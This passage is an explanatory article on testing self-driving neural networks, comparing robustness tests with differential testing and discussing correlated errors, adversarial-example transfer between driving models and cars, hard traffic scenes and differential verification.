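| Size of the change | Small | Any size that leaves a sensible scene |
| Systems needed | One | At least two |
| A failure shows | The model is unstable here | The systems differ here |
| A pass shows | The model was stable under the changes tried | The systems agreed on this input |

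To tell whether an unstable output from one model, or a disagreement between two systems, includes an error, a tester needs to know how much error is acceptable. Suppose errors up to 0.1 are acceptable and both the robustness test and the comparison flag outputs that differ by more than 0.1. Either test can then raise a false alarm. For example, outputs of −0.07 and 0.08 differ by 0.15, although both are acceptably close to the correct steering angle of 0.

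Neither test identifies which output is wrong. In a robustness test, the model may even be wrong on the original image and right on the changed one.

### Four cases with a known answer

Suppose the correct steering angle is 0 and the tolerance for both tests is 0.1, or 2.5 degrees. Networks A and B each process an image and a slightly altered copy. The arrows show how each network's output changes from the original to the altered copy, and the comparison between networks uses their outputs on the altered copy.

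| Case | A | B | Robustness test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only B moves | 0 → 0 | 0.01 → 0.25 | Catches B | Catches it (gap 0.25) |
| 2. Both move together | 0 → 0.25 | 0 → 0.25 | Catches both | Misses it (gap 0) |
| 3. Only B is wrong throughout | 0 → 0 | 0.20 → 0.20 | Misses it | Catches it (gap 0.20) |
| 4. Both are wrong throughout | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.20 → 0.20 | Misses it | Misses it (gap 0) |

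The networks' outputs might change together because the alteration resembles a lane marking and both learned to follow lane markings. B might be wrong throughout because its training recordings came from a car with a misaligned steering sensor. If A had learned from the same recordings, it would be wrong throughout too, and neither test would detect the error.

Running both tests takes little more work than running one. A tester who checks the robustness of A and B already has all four outputs and only has to subtract different pairs of them. Together, the tests cover the first three cases. The fourth needs outside evidence, such as the angle a human driver chose or a closed-loop drive that ends off the road. If the original image comes with a recorded human angle of 0, an ordinary accuracy check would catch the steady errors of 0.20 without an altered image.

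### How shared errors weaken a comparison

Pei and colleagues acknowledged that their method can't find a mistake that all the tested networks make. They considered this a minor problem in practice because developers build and train most networks independently, so the networks are unlikely to all make the same mistake. But a search that saves only disagreements can't show how many shared mistakes it missed. Their own three steering networks had also learned from the same recordings, so their training was not fully independent.

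Comparing two systems misses the errors they share. Suppose each system makes an error on 1% of scenes. If the errors are independent, both systems are wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of scenes. The second system is then right on 99% of the scenes where the first is wrong, so comparing them reveals 99% of the first system's errors.

Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.3. A correlation of 0 means that an error by one system says nothing about the other, and a correlation of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same scenes. For two systems with the same error rate p and a correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

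p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3, this is 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099 = 0.00307, or about 0.31%. In a million scenes, each system makes 10,000 errors, and about 3,070 of them are shared, so the comparison reveals about 69% of each system's errors. If the errors were independent, the systems would share only 100, and the comparison would reveal 99%.

The share of errors that the comparison reveals simplifies to (1 − p)(1 − ρ). When errors are rare, this share depends almost entirely on the correlation, so making both systems more accurate hardly raises it. If each system fails on 0.1% of scenes and the correlation is still 0.3, the comparison reveals 70% of the errors. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 at the original error rate would raise the share to 89%.

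These figures assume that when both systems are wrong, they give similar wrong answers. If one steers too far left and the other too far right, comparing them still reveals the error. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, since the real value depends on the systems and the scenes.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program have independent errors. They studied N-version programming, in which people write several versions of a program separately, run them together and use the majority's output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models can now write extra versions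 cheaply.

Knight and Leveson also wrote that some engineers wanted to run just two versions on many inputs and assume that the output was correct whenever the two agreed. This is differential testing, and it relies on the same assumption, that separately written programs rarely fail on the same input.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

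The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs.

The effect on a comparison depends heavily on which programs a tester compares. Version 8 failed on 323 inputs, and these are the numbers it shared with five of the programs from the other university:

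| Compared with | That program's own failures | Failures shared with version 8 | Share of version 8's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 20 | 936 | 323 | 100% |
| Version 26 | 883 | 110 | 34% |
| Version 25 | 97 | 94 | 29% |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 36 | 11% |
| Version 24 | 260 | 0 | 0% |

A tester who compared version 8 only with version 20 might have found none of version 8's failures. If the two programs had failed independently, they would have failed together on less than one of the million inputs on average. Comparing version 8 with version 22, the least reliable of the 27 programs, would have exposed about 89% of version 8's failures, but the tester would also have had to sort through thousands of version 22's own. A good program to compare against therefore makes different mistakes from the program being tested, even if it makes more of them.

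A comparison would miss at most the shared failures. Each program produced 241 results per input, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any result was wrong. Two programs could therefore fail on the same input with different wrong results, and comparing all 241 would have detected the difference.

Some shared failures happened because several programmers misunderstood the same parts of the task. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle between them and see whether it is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

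The result doesn't transfer directly to driving. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Neural networks also learn from examples, so they don't inherit a programmer's weak grasp of geometry. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

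In one respect, though, driving networks are less independent than the students' programs, because developers often train them on the same public recordings and may start from the same pretrained image network. If a recording contains few wet roads at night, every network that learns from it will have few examples of them in its training data. The experiment doesn't show how large the correlation is for driving systems, but it makes independence a poor default assumption.

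Measuring the correlation between systems' errors also gets harder as the systems improve. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. For example, if two systems each fail once in 100,000 scenes, independent errors would coincide once in 10 billion. A tester would need tens of billions of scenes to confirm that the real rate was that low.

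### Attacks tuned to one driving model

Adversarial examples offer another way to study shared errors. Researchers alter an input to fool one model, then test it on a second. The input transfers if it fools the second model too. When the transfer rate is low, an input that breaks one model usually leaves the others working, so the models disagree, as a comparison requires.

Deng and colleagues tested whether images altered to attack one driving network also work on others. They used Epoch, DAVE-2 and a steering version of the image network VGG16, all trained on Udacity recordings, and counted an attack as successful when the altered image changed a network's output by more than 0.3. Excluding one weak method, the attacks succeeded about 98% of the time on the network they were made for. When altered images were reused on the other networks, the average success rate was only about 4%. These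 18 results ranged from 0.1% to 30%, and without the highest, the average would be under 3%.

So most of these images would probably have made the networks disagree. But the transfer rate doesn't measure disagreement exactly. An image that moves one network's output by 0.35 and another's by 0.28 in the same direction hasn't transferred by this definition, yet if the two outputs started out equal, they would now differ by only 0.07.

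The low rate surprised Deng and colleagues, because earlier research had found that adversarial examples often transfer between image classifiers. They suggest that networks that predict a number may fit their data in more varied ways than classifiers do. The demanding threshold may also contribute, since a steering network's output has to move by 7.5 degrees, while a classifier near a boundary changes its label after a tiny shift. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) links poor transfer more generally to the way adversarial examples depend on the particular model's features and gradients.

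Other driving studies suggest that shared parts affect how well attacks transfer between models. *UniAda* (2026) found only weak transfer from one driving model, CILRS, to a related one, CILR. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), by contrast, an attack made for one variant of the driving model TCP succeeded 100% of the time against other variants. The variants differed in some later layers but used the same type of image network.

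Bouzidi and colleagues found both patterns among four recent end-to-end planners. Three belong to the GTRS family and share an image network and camera image preprocessing. The fourth, DiffusionDrive, has a different design. Transfer was close to zero between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners but noticeable within the GTRS family. A change made for GTRS-DP cut that planner's NAVSIM score from 0.87 to 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same change lowered GTRS-Dense's score from 0.86 to 0.78. The drops in score are more informative here than the reported success rates, which are 100% even for some transferred changes that lowered the score by only 0.03.

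Bouzidi and colleagues attribute part of the difference to image size. DiffusionDrive shrinks its camera images more than the GTRS planners do, which alters fine patterns of pixel changes before they reach the network. Shrinking protects against such patterns but not against ordinary problems like fog or glare, which remain after resizing. Low transfer of these patterns between systems is therefore weak evidence that the systems make different mistakes in everyday driving.

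Successive versions of one product often keep the same image network. Inputs that fool one network often fool closely related ones too, which suggests that comparing versions would miss many of the image network's weaknesses, because both versions would tend to make the same mistake.

### Altered traffic signs and production cars

Production cars add another difference because the neural network is only one part of the system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether attacks developed on research models also work on cars that people can buy. They used three published methods of altering a traffic sign so that software fails to recognize it, and generated each alteration with two research models.

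Wang and colleagues tried the altered signs on four recent car models. Two of the cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and alteration. They tested each combination three times. In 28 of them, the altered sign never fooled the car, and in the other two it did every time. The overall transfer rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original studies' own transfer tests.

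Both successful alterations were on stop signs, and both fooled the same car. The other car that could read stop signs recognized them, so comparing the two cars would have exposed both failures. None of the six altered stop signs fooled both cars. This fits Pei and colleagues' view, but six signs and two cars are a very small sample. Three attempts can also miss an occasional failure. If an altered sign fooled a car 20% of the time, there would be about a 50% chance that it never fooled the car in three attempts.

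Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for the low rate. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, even if the sign was hidden for a minute. An alteration then has to work continuously, because a single correct detection puts the sign in memory. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the car that both alterations fooled had such a memory, and none of the six altered stop signs fooled the car without one.

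Results for a sign-recognition network aren't enough to determine how often two cars will fail together. Two cars could contain the same faulty network and still behave differently because only one keeps past signs in memory. Cars with quite different networks could also fail together if both still had a sign in memory that no longer applied.

### Hard traffic and errors that systems share

An altered image exploits the details of one model, whereas a sudden cut-in is difficult for any driver. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) changed the path of one vehicle in recorded traffic to make it drive aggressively, and generated matching camera video. It kept a scene only if the car under test could get through safely by following its recorded path, so each scene had at least one safe solution.

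Four end-to-end driving systems planned paths through these scenes, and the table shows the average collision rates of those paths. For a fair comparison, the ordinary scenes also use generated video.

| System | Ordinary scenes | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.16% | 1.67% |

Collision rates for all four systems rose to between about 7 and 19 times as high. The search for difficult scenes scored each scene by how closely the aggressive vehicle approached the car, without running any of the four systems, so the difficulty wasn't tuned to one system's weaknesses. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), UniAD and VAD likewise did well in normal traffic and worse when other vehicles drove aggressively.

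Xu and colleagues also report that aggressive behaviour that made one system fail often made others fail. The collision rates alone don't prove that the systems failed on the same scenes, because at rates of 1% to 7%, each could have failed on different ones.

Differences in difficulty between scenes are enough to create shared errors, even between systems that have nothing in common. Suppose about 3.3% of scenes are hard, and neither of two systems ever fails on the rest. Each system fails on about 31% of the hard scenes, independently of the other. Each then fails on about 1% of all scenes, and both fail on about 0.31%. These figures match the earlier calculation, which had a correlation of 0.3.

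In this example, adding a third system of the same kind would raise the share of the first system's errors that comparison reveals from 69% to about 91%. When the first system makes an error, the chance that both others make one too is about 0.31 × 0.31, or 9%. The gain would disappear if the third system had learned the same mistake from the same data.

In driving, then, Pei and colleagues' expectation holds fairly well for altered images tuned to one network, as long as the networks don't share major parts. It is much less reliable for difficult traffic, where testers most need to find errors.

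### Why attackers and testers look for different inputs

A tester comparing driving systems needs an input that makes their outputs differ from one another. An attacker who doesn't know what software a passing car runs instead wants a single altered sign or image that pushes every system's output away from the right answer.

The best input for the attacker can therefore be useless to the tester. The tester may also value an image that makes two networks differ by 3 degrees. That difference may be too small to cause a crash, but it shows that an update changed something.

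Attackers and testers also work under different limits. An attacker's change has to go unnoticed, or at least look harmless, and last until the car's sensors detect it. A tester can darken the whole image or add heavy rain, and needs only one copy of the result. Testing with large, visible changes may therefore reveal little about the effects of the small ones an attacker would choose.

To find inputs that fool all the systems, a security team has to test each system's robustness separately and then look for alterations that several of them fail on. Comparing the systems can't find these inputs, because the systems don't disagree when an attack works on all of them. Bouzidi and colleagues expect attacks to transfer better if their designers target several models at once, so the low transfer rates between unrelated models may not hold against a determined attacker.

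Comparing systems can still help against an attack on one known model. In a car that runs two networks, as in *Arguing Machines*, an altered image that fools only one could trigger a warning by making them disagree. This protection is weaker if the networks are closely related or the attacker knows about both.

Deng and colleagues recommend that developers keep the details of their models secret, because their attacks worked much better on the model they were made for than on other models. Secrecy isn't an option for an open-source system such as openpilot. It also doesn't reduce errors in ordinary traffic, which happen whether or not anyone has seen the model.

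### Proving that two networks stay close

All of these tests try a limited number of inputs. Formal methods can cover every input in a region by calculating limits on what a network could output. The most common kind checks one network, for example by trying to prove the robustness condition. Differential verification does the same for the difference between two networks. For an original network f, a second network f′ and a region X of inputs, it tries to prove that

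|f(x) − f′(x)| < ε for every x in X

The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes this as a way to check a compressed network against the original.

Calculating limits for each network's output separately and then subtracting them gives limits on the difference that are too wide. Suppose f(x) = x and f′(x) = 0.99x, for x between 0 and 10. The first output lies between 0 and 10 and the second between 0 and 9.9. From these two ranges alone, the difference could be anything from −9.9 to 10. Subtracting the formulas first gives 0.01x, so the difference is never more than 0.1.

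*ReluDiff* (2020) applies this idea to whole networks. It pairs each neuron in one network with its counterpart in the other and moves through both networks together, calculating a range for the difference between each pair. If the final range is too wide to prove the condition, the method splits the region into smaller parts and tries again, starting with the input value that most influences the difference.

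The calculated ranges can be wider than the true ranges, but not narrower. A successful proof is therefore reliable, but a failed one doesn't show that the networks differ by more than ε. *NeuroDiff* (2020) reduces this problem with closer approximations and is several orders of magnitude faster. The survey also mentions DiffRNN, an extension for networks that process sequences.

Nobody appears to have applied these methods to driving models. They were designed mainly for comparing a network with its compressed version, which has nearly the same structure. Pairing neurons makes little sense for two planners with different designs, such as UniAD and DiffusionDrive, or for a modular stack that contains ordinary program code. Two other obstacles are the size of modern planners and the difficulty of describing "every foggy version of this road" as a region of pixel values.

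The most realistic first use in driving would be comparing a small steering network with its compressed copy. If engineers had already tested the original thoroughly, a proof that the two never differ by more than ε on any image in the region would let them reuse much of that evidence, because the copy's error there could exceed the original's by at most ε. The copy would also keep the original's faults. If the original steered 0.20 too far on one of those images, the copy would steer too far by almost the same amount.
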